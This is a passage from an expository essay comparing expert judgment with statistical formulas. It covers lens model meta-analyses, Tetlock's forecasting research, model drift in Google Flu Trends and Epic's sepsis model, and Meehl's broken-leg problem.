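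A model of the pathologists' judgments would not have predicted these patients' survival any better. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists what appear to be the same 193 biopsies, and the models of three pathologists were .01 less accurate than the pathologists themselves. Such a model applies a pathologist's weights consistently, which doesn't help if the weights don't predict survival. The codes did contain information about survival, but using it required an equation fitted to outcomes or a better guess at the weights.

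In Dawes's smallest example, two weak cues became useful when combined. In Oregon, 27 people recorded how often they made love with their partner and how often they argued, and rated how happy the relationship was. Neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor of happiness, but the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated .40 with it. With so few people the figure is imprecise, though a similar study in Texas found a correlation of .81 among 28 couples. The Texas study asked about happiness after the record-keeping, so people may have based their answers partly on their records.

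He knew of one published exception to the rule that models beat their judges. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers 72 percent. Goldberg later pointed out that several ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. Libby had found that 77 percent of the officers did better than their models, but after Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72 percent of the models did better than their officers, so the result depended on how the data were prepared. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, more than either the officers or their models.

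### What the meta-analyses add

Dawes had five data sets. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 works published between 1954 and 2006, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, *G* was .81, *Re* .79, *Rs* .80 and *C* .05. Experts and other judges reached an accuracy of .55, and the models of their judgments reached .64. The published version (2008) counts 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

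| Forecaster | Goldberg's psychologists | Average of 259 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | .28 | .55 |
| Model of the judge | .31 | .64 |
| Best weighted sum | .46 | .79 |

In this meta-analysis, consistency adds .09 on average and better weights add a further .15. Kahneman and Klein conclude from it that consistency accounts for much of the formulas' advantage, which is fair, though the average gain from better weights is larger. The .15 is probably too high, because fitting the best weighted sum and scoring it on the same cases overstates its accuracy, and the average judge in these studies dealt with only 88 cases. The shares also vary by task. In the Illinois study of grades, a model of the judge added .17 and regression only another .07.

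The average *C* of .05 is far below the .46 that the tutor would need, or even the .25. Many experimental papers gave no value for *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those, so the average is partly assumed. They also found signs that judges sometimes used information the researchers didn't know about. *C* averaged .13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with .03 where the researchers supplied them. An expert's private knowledge therefore contributes more in work that resembles ordinary practice, though its contribution is still small.

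More cues made it harder to find good weights. *G* was .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more than three, while *Rs* did not depend on the number of cues. Someone reading a thick file has more information than someone with two numbers, but is less likely to weight it correctly.

Two further meta-analyses left out studies in which the judges received feedback, because people at work rarely get it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covered 31 studies with 49 tasks and corrected the results for faults such as unreliable measurement of the outcome. The correction made models of judges look more successful. In Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), the average gain from replacing a judge with a model was .07 over 52 tasks with 1,110 models, and the models were ahead in 42 of the tasks. The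 corrected gain, over 44 of these tasks, was .23.

The uncorrected .07 is the better guide for anyone thinking of using such a model, because the corrected figure estimates what the result would be with perfectly reliable measurement, and a clinic has to use the imperfect instruments it has.

Gains varied widely between tasks. Models of students who estimated marathon times from descriptions of the runners gained between .16 and .24. Models of four weather forecasters gained nothing over the forecasters themselves, whether the task was to predict maximum temperature, minimum temperature or rain. Models of seven meteorologists who judged the chance of hail lost .01. A gain of zero can mean that the forecasters applied their weights almost perfectly, or that their extra knowledge made up for their lapses.

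Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures do not settle whether experts have less to gain from models than novices do, because the result reverses when a few tasks are dropped. In one analysis, models gained .03 over experts and .12 over novices. In another, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the uncorrected gains were .13 over experts and .02 over novices.

### Very weak cues and very strong ones

Kahneman and Klein conclude from these findings that formulas should clearly outperform human judgment in two situations. The first is an environment with low validity, meaning that the cues predict the outcome poorly even when used as well as possible. People then have trouble noticing which cues matter and using them consistently. A statistical analysis can detect a weak relation in a large set of records, and a formula applies it in every case. The second is an environment with such high validity that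 almost every human error is a lapse of attention. Their example is the automatic trains at airports, where a human driver would know what to do but would occasionally fail to do it.

Between these extremes, an expert can come close to a formula. Kahneman and Klein argue that people given enough practice and quick feedback will find a simple, strong cue. They say the studies in Meehl's tradition have produced no clear case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula found. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it. Interviewers who questioned them closely identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A formula built from the published signs would have left these out.

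The lens model equation shows why the gap changes. These three tasks and their values are invented:

| Task | *Re* | *G* | *Rs* | *C* | Expert | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak cues | .30 | .60 | .60 | .05 | .15 | .30 |
| A few clear cues | .80 | .97 | .95 | .30 | .79 | .80 |
| Almost complete predictability | .99 | 1.00 | .97 | .30 | .97 | .99 |

With weak cues, the expert is half as accurate as the formula, though neither predicts well. With a few clear cues, the expert nearly matches the formula, having learned nearly the right weights and knowing some of what the formula misses. The *C* of .30 is generous, and with the average of .05 that Karelaia and Hogarth found, the expert's accuracy would fall to .75. In the last row, the expert's extra knowledge is nearly useless because the formula leaves almost no variation to explain. With an accuracy of .97 against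 the formula's .99, the expert leaves about three times as much of the variation in outcomes unexplained, which is a large difference if the errors are train crashes.

When the cues have zero validity, the formula's advantage disappears too, because using worthless cues consistently does not improve a prediction. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices close to zero validity.

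The argument is plausible, but it has less direct support than its fame suggests. It assumes that people are worse at finding and applying the right weights when cues are weak. Karelaia and Hogarth looked for this pattern in their 259 tasks and did not find it. The correlation between *G* and *Re* was −.01, and between *Rs* and *Re* it was .08. Relative to what was possible, people did about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. If *G* and *Rs* stay at their averages, a judge without extra knowledge gets about two thirds of the formula's accuracy at every level of *Re*. The judge then falls short of the formula by about .10 when *Re* is .30 and by about .31 when *Re* is .90, so in correlation terms formulas would gain most where validity is high.

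The two findings can both be right, because they may concern different people. Many of the 259 tasks were experiments in which participants made a few dozen judgments from unfamiliar cues. High predictability doesn't help people much if they have no time to learn. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses and fire commanders with years of practice, whose work gives them the chance to find the strong cues. Their claim about weak cues is also about individual cues, and a task can be highly predictable because it has many weak ones. The lower *G* in tasks with more than three cues fits this reading.

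But the middle of the range is mostly an inference. Nobody tested the neonatal nurses against a formula on the same infants, so their skill doesn't show that they would have matched one. The weather forecasters are better evidence that practised people can apply their knowledge without wasting much of it. But that study compared the forecasters with models of their own judgments, and a formula fitted to the weather might have beaten both the forecasters and the models.

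### Recht's derivation

Recht uses a few lines of algebra, and no psychology, to argue that scoring by averages nearly decides the contest between formulas and experts. A forecaster makes a prediction *p* for each person, who either has the outcome (1) or does not (0). A function *S* scores each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average score over all *N* people. The forecaster may use only each person's record, so people with the same record must get the same prediction.

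The average can therefore be rearranged by putting people with identical records into groups. If a group contains *n* people and a share *q* of them have the outcome, the average score is the sum, over all groups, of

(*n*/*N*) · [*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0)]

The only information about individuals left in the expression is how many share a record and what fraction of those had the outcome. The best prediction for a group is the *p* that gives the part in square brackets its best value, and for a given scoring method this *p* depends only on *q*.

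If 30 of 100 parolees with identical records will violate parole, the way to get the most yes-or-no forecasts right is to predict success for all 100, which is correct 70 times. An expert who knows that about 30 will violate parole may be tempted to pick out 30 of them, but can expect to be right only about 58 times because the records are identical. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores better. Giving every man a 30 percent chance of violation scores .21 on average, while 50 percent scores .25. The group's own rate, 30 percent, gives the best score of any single probability applied to all the men.

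Recht concludes from this that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition", which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. The algebra is correct, though, and it explains why treating identical cases differently reduces accuracy. If an expert gives different forecasts for two men with the same record, at least one forecast is worse than the best prediction, unless two predictions happen to be equally good.

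The formula and the expert both have to estimate the *q* in the derivation, because it is the rate among the people whose outcomes are being predicted. The derivation sets a limit on how well any forecaster using only the same records can do, but it does not show whether the formula or the expert gets closer to that limit.

An expert could in principle learn the rates. A parole officer who remembered that about 30 in 100 men with a certain record had failed, and who said "30 percent" every time that record came up, would predict as accurately as the table. Experiments like Goldberg's found that most people don't do this. The participants neither gave the evidence the best weights nor applied their weights consistently.

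Formulas also have trouble with the rates. Burgess scored 21 cues as one or zero, which allows more than two million different records, but he had files on only 3,000 men. Most possible records matched none of these men, so he could not have looked up a rate for each. Adding up the points assumes that men with the same total are alike, whichever cues produced it. Every practical formula needs some such shortcut. An expert who knew better which records to group together could beat the formula, and *C* measures part of that possible advantage.

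The studies' results are also too mixed for formulas to be winning by definition. Grove's review found slightly more ties than wins for the formula, and the later review of doctors' forecasts found that doctors and formulas were about equally good at ranking patients by risk. Recht's own warnings help explain why formulas don't always win. A statistical rule may use too few or too many cues, the cues may carry no information, and records about people often have gaps that statisticians have no very good way to fill.

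Dawes's equal-weight formulas are also a problem for the argument. They use no table of rates, only someone's opinion about which cues matter and which way each one points, yet they beat the judges in all five of his data sets. They ranked the cases better because they counted every cue, in the right direction, every time. They did not win by estimating *q* more accurately, since a sum of standardised scores is not a probability.

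## Stable relations between cues and outcomes

Validity is how strongly a cue predicts an outcome, and stability is whether the relation found in past cases still holds in the cases now being predicted. A cue can have one without the other. Low validity limits how accurately either an expert or a formula can predict from those cues. When stability is low, even a rule that fitted past cases well may be wrong today.

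Kahneman and Klein treat the strength and stability of cues together when they discuss human skill, because their definition of a high-validity environment already requires stable relationships between cues and later events. They treat stability separately when they list five conditions for building and using a formula: the right variables, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and "a low likelihood that changing conditions will render the algorithm obsolete". The remedies also differ, since weak cues require better information and unstable ones newer information.

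### Weak cues in politics and family life

The best-known study of expert forecasting under low validity ran for almost 20 years. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes of each event from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might fall below, within or above a given range. According to a biographical note to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, the study included 284 experts and 28,000 predictions.

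The experts did only a little better than chance. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. One group of experts did worse than random guessing, and another beat chance and sometimes the simple rules, though not by much. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the better forecasters as "foxes", who piece together many small facts and readily change their minds, and the worse ones as "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

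Kahneman and Klein note that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this to the environment. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could have forecast how.

That explanation covers only part of Tetlock's result. Collins reports that more sophisticated statistical models, based on the recent course of events, beat the experts by a wide margin. The cues must therefore have contained useful information that the experts failed to use. Kahneman and Klein's reading fits distant events better. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and that those who do still fail to beat simple extrapolation. In a later tournament,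 the best forecasters predicted events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days ahead. The validity of the same information therefore depends on how far ahead the event is.

The Fragile Families Challenge measured how well cues predicted life outcomes when the relations between them had little chance to change. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also supplied six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction,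 and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a job training programme. Researchers had to predict these outcomes for the other half. The outcomes for both halves came from the same round of interviews, so a rule fitted to one half had no time to go out of date.

The organisers scored the 160 teams with a version of *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

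A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Those scores correspond to correlations of roughly .45 and .22.

A simple baseline with only four variables predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from age nine. Salganik and colleagues also found that the entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The size of an error depended heavily on which family a team was predicting and only slightly on the method.

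The teams' shared failure suggests a limit in the data, but it doesn't show exactly where the limit lies. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome among people with identical records, so no method can remove it without new information. Learning error is the gap between a prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record. The contest's learning error may have been large, because teams had 12,942 variables but only 2,121 families to learn from. The validity of the full set of variables could therefore be higher than the best team's score of 0.2.

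Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to see what the data had missed. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. A girl they call Bella did worse than expected after her father died and her mother became depressed. Both events came after the researchers had collected the last cues.

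An expert who had only the survey answers would have the same irreducible error as the algorithms. A teacher who knew about the basement might have predicted Charles's grades better, but the contest didn't include any such teachers.

### How a rule goes out of date

A rule can lose accuracy because the mix of cases changes or because the relation between a cue and the outcome changes. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, calls these covariate shift and concept drift. In its examples, covariate shift occurs when the average age of a patient population rises, and concept drift occurs when a hospital changes its diagnostic protocols, so that the same image leads to a different diagnosis. The guide treats a change in the base rate separately, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common.

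A change in the mix of cases can lower a rule's overall accuracy without making its forecasts worse for any individual. For example, a parole score might be right for 90 percent of low-risk men and 60 percent of high-risk men. If the two groups are equally large, the score is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose courts then stop sending most low-risk men to prison, so that four fifths of parole candidates are high-risk. Overall accuracy falls to 66 percent, although the score is as accurate as before within each group. An expert would probably find the new cases harder too. The rule itself becomes less trustworthy only if the new cases are of a kind that was rare in the old records.

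Forecasts become wrong when the relation between a cue and the outcome changes. Burgess's score gave no point to a man with no work record, because such men had often violated parole. Suppose a slump had then left many reliable young men without a first job. Having no work record would have become a weaker sign that a man would violate parole, but the score would have counted it as before. Adding thousands of files from before the slump would not have corrected the error. In Recht's derivation, the slump would have changed *q*, the group's true rate, while the score kept the old value.

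### Models that lost accuracy with age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examined how often this happens to models in ordinary use by simulating that use on past data. The study used 32 sets of dated records on the weather in Basel, delays at 15 US airports, waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the next day's closing price of 11 shares. (It is easy to predict a share's price level from the day before, but not whether the price will rise.) It tested four standard kinds of model: a penalised linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network.

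For each pairing of a model with a data set, Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each run picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it on cases from a later period. They then calculated

relative error = (squared error at the later date) / (squared error at the time of training)

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. All the models predicted well at first, with an *R*² of 0.7 to 0.9. In 91 percent of the 128 pairings, accuracy declined as the model aged.

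That figure includes both mild declines and collapses. Some models hardly changed for several years. One neural network was accurate for a year before its accuracy collapsed, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate. In other pairings of model and data, the typical error remained low but the gap between good and bad runs widened, so an organisation that tracked only the typical error would have missed the problem.

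Vela and colleagues argue from such contrasts that ageing is distinct from drift in the data. But a fixed model always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its errors can grow systematically only if the new cases differ from the old ones. The researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes in the outcome, but the relation between the cues and the outcome could still have changed. Their results show that the same change in the data can badly degrade one model and barely affect another. They did not compare any of the models with experts.

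### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used people's web searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries, fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007, and tested the resulting model on data from 2007 and 2008. In that test, the estimates had an average correlation of .97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). However, correlation does not measure constant bias. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each forecast is 10 too low.

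The model was built on data from years in which flu came in winter, and it failed in 2009, when swine flu spread in the summer. The engineers replaced it with a version that used about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50 percent. One likely reason is that news reports led healthy people to search for flu, which made the searches a less reliable sign of illness. Google updated the model twice more and shut it down in 2015.

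Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared all of Google Flu Trends' estimates from 2007 to 2015 with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the most recent week's. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, while a forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. With the first-release figures, the rule's error was still lower, at 0.27 against 0.42.

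They take this as evidence for simple rules over complicated ones. Castle (2021), in her *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, thinks the rule did well because it adapts quickly. Suppose the average share of flu visits jumps from 2 to 5 percent. A model built around the old average will be about 3 points too low every week until someone notices the change and updates the model. The recency rule will be that far off only once, because the next week it starts from the new level.

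Adapting this fast has a cost. Last week's figure includes last week's random variation, so when nothing has changed, the squared error of the recency rule is on average twice that of a model that knows the true average. If σ² is the variance of the weekly noise and δ is the size of the jump, the expected squared errors after the first week are:

| | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
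| Fixed model | σ² | σ² + δ² |
| Recency rule | 2σ² | 2σ² |

The recency rule is better than the old model only when the jump, δ, is larger than the usual weekly noise, σ.

Castle also points out that the rule can't forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the rule's forecast is always half the actual number. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, proposes another rule for such situations, which predicts that the latest trend will continue. A complicated model can also adapt if someone designs it to. Castle cites work in which search data did help forecast flu.

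Castle's explanation is more convincing, since a simple rule that always predicted the average flu level of past years would also have missed the 2009 outbreak. These results do not favour expert judgment either, because the recency rule is itself a formula. The rule also depends on a new official figure every week, and few tasks in Meehl's tradition provide anything similar.

### A hospital model in other hospitals

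Relations between cues and outcomes can also differ from place to place. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model's weights were fixed. In tests by outside researchers, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

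Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

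Local tuning may not be the main reason for the improvement. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. Wong and colleagues suspect, for example, that using antibiotic orders as a cue made the original model less accurate. When doctors order antibiotics, they often already suspect an infection, so the meaning of that cue depends on what doctors in a particular hospital usually do.

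Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert cut-off at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its at 37. At those cut-offs, only 13 percent of the patients flagged at Michigan and 25 percent of those flagged at Emory developed sepsis. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or overload its staff with false alarms.

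The study cannot show how well the new version will perform over the long term, because each health system's data covered only the period right after it introduced the model (two months at Emory and about 17 months at Oregon Health & Science University). A weak model can stay in service for years. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out.

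### When an expert overtakes an outdated formula

The effect of a change on the contest between formula and expert depends on how much each loses and how many cases come afterwards. Suppose a formula is right in 80 percent of cases before a change and 60 percent after it, while an expert is right in 72 percent throughout. (These figures are invented.) If a share *s* of all cases comes after the change, the formula's overall accuracy is 80 − 20*s* percent:

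| Cases after the change | Formula, percent right | Expert, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 72 |
| 20 percent | 76 | 72 |
| 40 percent | 72 | 72 |
| 60 percent | 68 | 72 |
| All | 60 | 72 |

The formula outperforms the expert overall as long as fewer than 40 percent of the cases come after the change. An organisation could reasonably prefer this formula to this expert if it expects its work to change only occasionally and replaces its formulas soon after each change.

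But the overall record is a poor guide to whether to use the expert or the formula now. Suppose the change comes after 600 cases. From case 601 the expert is 12 points more accurate, but the formula's total remains higher until case 1,000, when both have been right 720 times. Anyone who compares only the totals will recommend the less accurate forecaster for those 400 cases. Published comparisons have the same weakness, because they show which forecaster was more accurate when the researchers collected their data.

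Scoring recent cases separately would reveal the problem much sooner. A formula with a true accuracy of 80 percent will usually score between 69 and 91 percent on a batch of 50 cases, so a score of 60 percent would be unusual. A small decline is much harder to detect. If accuracy fell from 80 to 76 percent, it would take about 400 cases for the drop to be twice the typical chance error.

Retraining can restore the formula's lead. If someone notices the change and retrains the formula after 100 of the new cases, and its accuracy returns to 78 percent, it will be right in 774 of the 1,000 cases, compared with the expert's 720. Retraining depends on a supply of new outcomes. Vela and colleagues say that doing it routinely requires a reliable signal that the model needs it, a safe automatic procedure, and constant access to recent outcomes. They add that health care and other high-risk industries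 have mostly avoided automatic retraining because an update can go wrong, for instance by making the model lose something it learned earlier.

Choosing how far back the training data should go also involves a trade-off. Old records may reflect relations that no longer hold, but recent ones may be too few or cover only part of the year. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher.

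### Whether experts notice change sooner

The example so far has assumed, in the expert's favor, that the change does not reduce the expert's accuracy. Experts also learn from past cases, however, so their accuracy may fall too. If it falls from 72 to *e* percent, the expert and the formula are equally accurate overall when 8/(*e* − 52) of all cases come after the change. That share is 57 percent if *e* is 66 and 80 percent if *e* is 62. If the expert's accuracy falls below the formula's 60 percent, the formula stays ahead however many cases follow. The argument for keeping an expert in case conditions change therefore holds only if the expert copes with the new conditions better than the old formula does.

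Kahneman and Klein give some reason to expect this. They regard the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise, and they mention doctors who sense that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis and look for another explanation. But they also describe firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves, so their experience could mislead them. Kahneman and Klein also discuss a review by James Shanteau, which found that experts tend to do well when the things they judge stay the same and less well when those things keep changing.

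An expert who notices one strange case may still miss a slow change in the relation between a cue and an outcome. If violations among men with steady work rose from 12 to 20 percent over several years, a parole officer would see more failures, but no single man would look unusual. A monthly count of violations would probably show the rise before the officer noticed it.

Tetlock's results also count against the idea that experts are good at anticipating change. A rule that predicts more of the same misses every turning point. The average expert could predict turning points but still did slightly worse than the rule, so errors elsewhere must have outweighed any benefit from foreseeing some changes, perhaps because experts predicted changes that never came. These results concern only forecasting. Recognising a change that has already begun may be easier, and the foxes' readiness to revise their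 opinions should help.

Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor both the performance of any formula that replaces human judgment and relevant changes in the environment. But they acknowledge that operators become more passive and less alert when an algorithm is in charge, an effect psychologists call automation bias. A person supervising a formula may therefore miss a change they could have noticed while doing the work themselves.

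None of these studies followed experts and a regularly retrained model through the same change, so they don't show which would have noticed it first. The best argument for the expert is that people can learn about the cause of a change before its effects appear in the outcomes. A parole officer who reads that the state has closed its job programme for released prisoners can start to doubt the score immediately. The violation figures needed to confirm that doubt and refit the score may take years to arrive.

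## Many similar cases, and the exceptional case

A parole officer who hears that a job programme has closed knows something about next year's parolees that the score leaves out. Experts often claim to have this kind of knowledge about a single person, accepting that the formula works for most patients but arguing that this one is different. Checking this requires knowing what happened to earlier patients who differed in the same way, and there may be very few.

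Meehl discussed such a patient in his 1957 article. A formula gives the patient a 0.75 chance of success, but the clinic's staff see a rare pattern in the case and expect failure. The clinic has files on three earlier patients with that pattern. If one of them succeeded, the observed success rate of 33 percent favors the staff's prediction, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that the data don't rule out by the usual standard, runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. Even if patients with this pattern really succeed 75 percent of the time, at most one of three will succeed about 16 percent of the time, so the files can't show whether the formula or the staff is right.

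If patients with the pattern kept succeeding at a rate of one in three, nine cases would be enough to rule out a true success rate of 75 percent. To show that failure is the better prediction, the staff need to rule out 50 percent, which would take about 40 cases. If one patient in 200 has the pattern, they would have to search about 8,000 files to find 40.

### Who decides which cases are similar

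The people who build a formula choose its cues, and that choice determines which cases count as similar. Burgess grouped parolees by their total points, while the staff in Meehl's example want to compare their patient with a much narrower group. Neither grouping is correct in itself, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others.

A narrow group resembles the patient more closely, but its success rate is less reliable. Suppose the patient's true chance of success is 60 percent. The formula's 75 percent, from a large and slightly unsuitable group, is 15 points too high. A rate calculated from three perfectly matched patients will typically be off by about 28 points through chance. The matched group gives the better estimate only once it contains about 11 patients.

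Experts who rely on intuition still choose a comparison group. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that even an expert who claims to judge purely by intuition will defend the judgment by citing experience with similar people. Those people are the expert's comparison group, but nobody else can see who they are or count how many of them succeeded.

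### Fitting a rule to few cases

A shortage of cases also makes it hard to build a formula in the first place. If a researcher fits an equation with *k* cues to *n* cases, and the cues are worthless, the equation will still appear to explain a share of the variation in outcomes. On average that share is

chance fit = *k* / (*n* − 1)

The chance fit is 20 percent with five cues and 26 cases, equivalent to a correlation of about .45, but only 1.3 percent with Goldberg's 11 scales and 861 patients. Dawes and colleagues describe a standard correction, which subtracts the chance fit from the observed share of variation explained and divides the result by one minus the chance fit. After this correction, an equation that seems to explain 40 percent of the variation in the 26 cases explains 25 percent.

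One remedy is to use a rule with less to fit, such as the equal weights that Dawes tested. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) discuss even simpler rules in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*. One of these, Take The Best, picks the larger of two things by checking cues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one on which they differ. To judge whether Nuremberg or Leipzig has more people, it might first check whether each city has a university. Both do, so it next checks for a football team and picks Nuremberg because only Nuremberg has one.

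Ignoring information this way can be harmless. If three yes-or-no cues should have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together can never outweigh the first, so a weighted sum and Take The Best always lead to the same choice. In computer simulations that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite, Take The Best sometimes predicted better than regression and equal weights.

They also describe a rule for deciding whether a child with pneumonia needs a certain type of antibiotic. The doctor prescribes the drug only if the child has had a fever for more than two days and is older than three. The rule identified 72 percent of the children at high risk of the infection that the drug treats, and a regression with the same two cues identified 75 percent. A slightly longer rule for patients with suspected heart disease did better than regression.

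These examples show that simple rules can compete with fitted ones, but not how their relative performance changes as the number of past cases falls. Katsikopoulos and colleagues use "scarce" to describe environments in which few cue values are known. The argument for simple rules in small samples rests instead on the chance-fit formula and Dawes's results with equal weights. Someone must also choose the right cues for a simple rule and put them in roughly the right order, which requires past outcomes or advice from someone who has seen them.

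### The broken leg

Some facts are so rare that no realistic sample will include them. Meehl gives the example of a professor who often goes to the cinema. A sociologist uses an equation based on age, academic subject and an introversion score to calculate a 0.90 probability that the professor will see a film tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the equation, which has no term for broken legs because none of the 750 people the sociologist studied had one.

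Critics of formulas have used this example ever since, but Meehl thought that most of the exceptions clinicians claim are unlike a broken leg, for four reasons:

- A broken leg is an objective fact that almost anyone can check.
- It has an almost perfect relation to staying at home.
- It has much the same effect on everyone, whatever their job or personality.
- Predicting its effect does not require any doubtful theory.

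A clinician who predicts that a patient will drop out of therapy because of hidden hostility towards authority may be right, but has much weaker grounds than the sociologist for overruling the formula. The clinician has to infer the hostility from interviews and ambiguous tests, and a colleague might not see it. Many hostile patients stay in therapy, and the effect of hostility may depend on the therapist and on the rest of the patient's personality. The prediction also relies on a theory of personality that other psychologists reject.

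A claimed exception may also be less unusual than it looks. The psychology department at Oregon planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. Before the rule took effect, Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated all of these applicants too low to have any chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every such applicant below the cut, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The ratings show that the committee would not have admitted the exceptions, but not that they would have done badly as students.

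### When it pays to overrule a formula

Suppose an expert reverses *k* of a formula's yes-or-no predictions and *r* of the reversals turn out to be right. If a reversal is right, the formula was wrong about that case. The formula alone would therefore have been right in the other *k* − *r* cases. The change in the number of correct predictions is

*r* − (*k* − *r*) = 2*r* − *k*

This is positive only if *r* is more than half of *k*, so reversals improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

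For example, a formula might be right about 75 of 100 patients. An expert reverses 20 of its predictions, correcting eight and making the other 12 wrong. The expert may remember the eight real exceptions well, but the number of correct predictions has fallen from 75 to 71.

The test is harder to pass when the formula's probability is closer to 0 or 1. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated formula gives a 0.75 chance of success, three succeed for every one who fails. A warning sign makes failure the better prediction only if it is more than three times as common among the patients who fail as among those who succeed. If the formula gives a 0.90 chance, the sign has to be more than nine times as common. A broken leg easily passes this test, but few signs in a psychologist's interview notes are likely to.

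Adjusting a probability requires less evidence than reversing a prediction. Under the Brier score, lowering a forecast from 0.75 to 0.60 improves accuracy on average if the true rate is below 0.675, the midpoint. The staff in Meehl's example could therefore reasonably lower their estimate of the patient's chances a little without predicting failure.

The test also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If failing to spot a violent man is much worse than holding a harmless one, a parole board may accept reversals that are usually wrong. But the board could also miss fewer violent men by changing the score's cut-off, so it would still need to show that an expert's reversals achieve the same reduction with fewer harmless men held.

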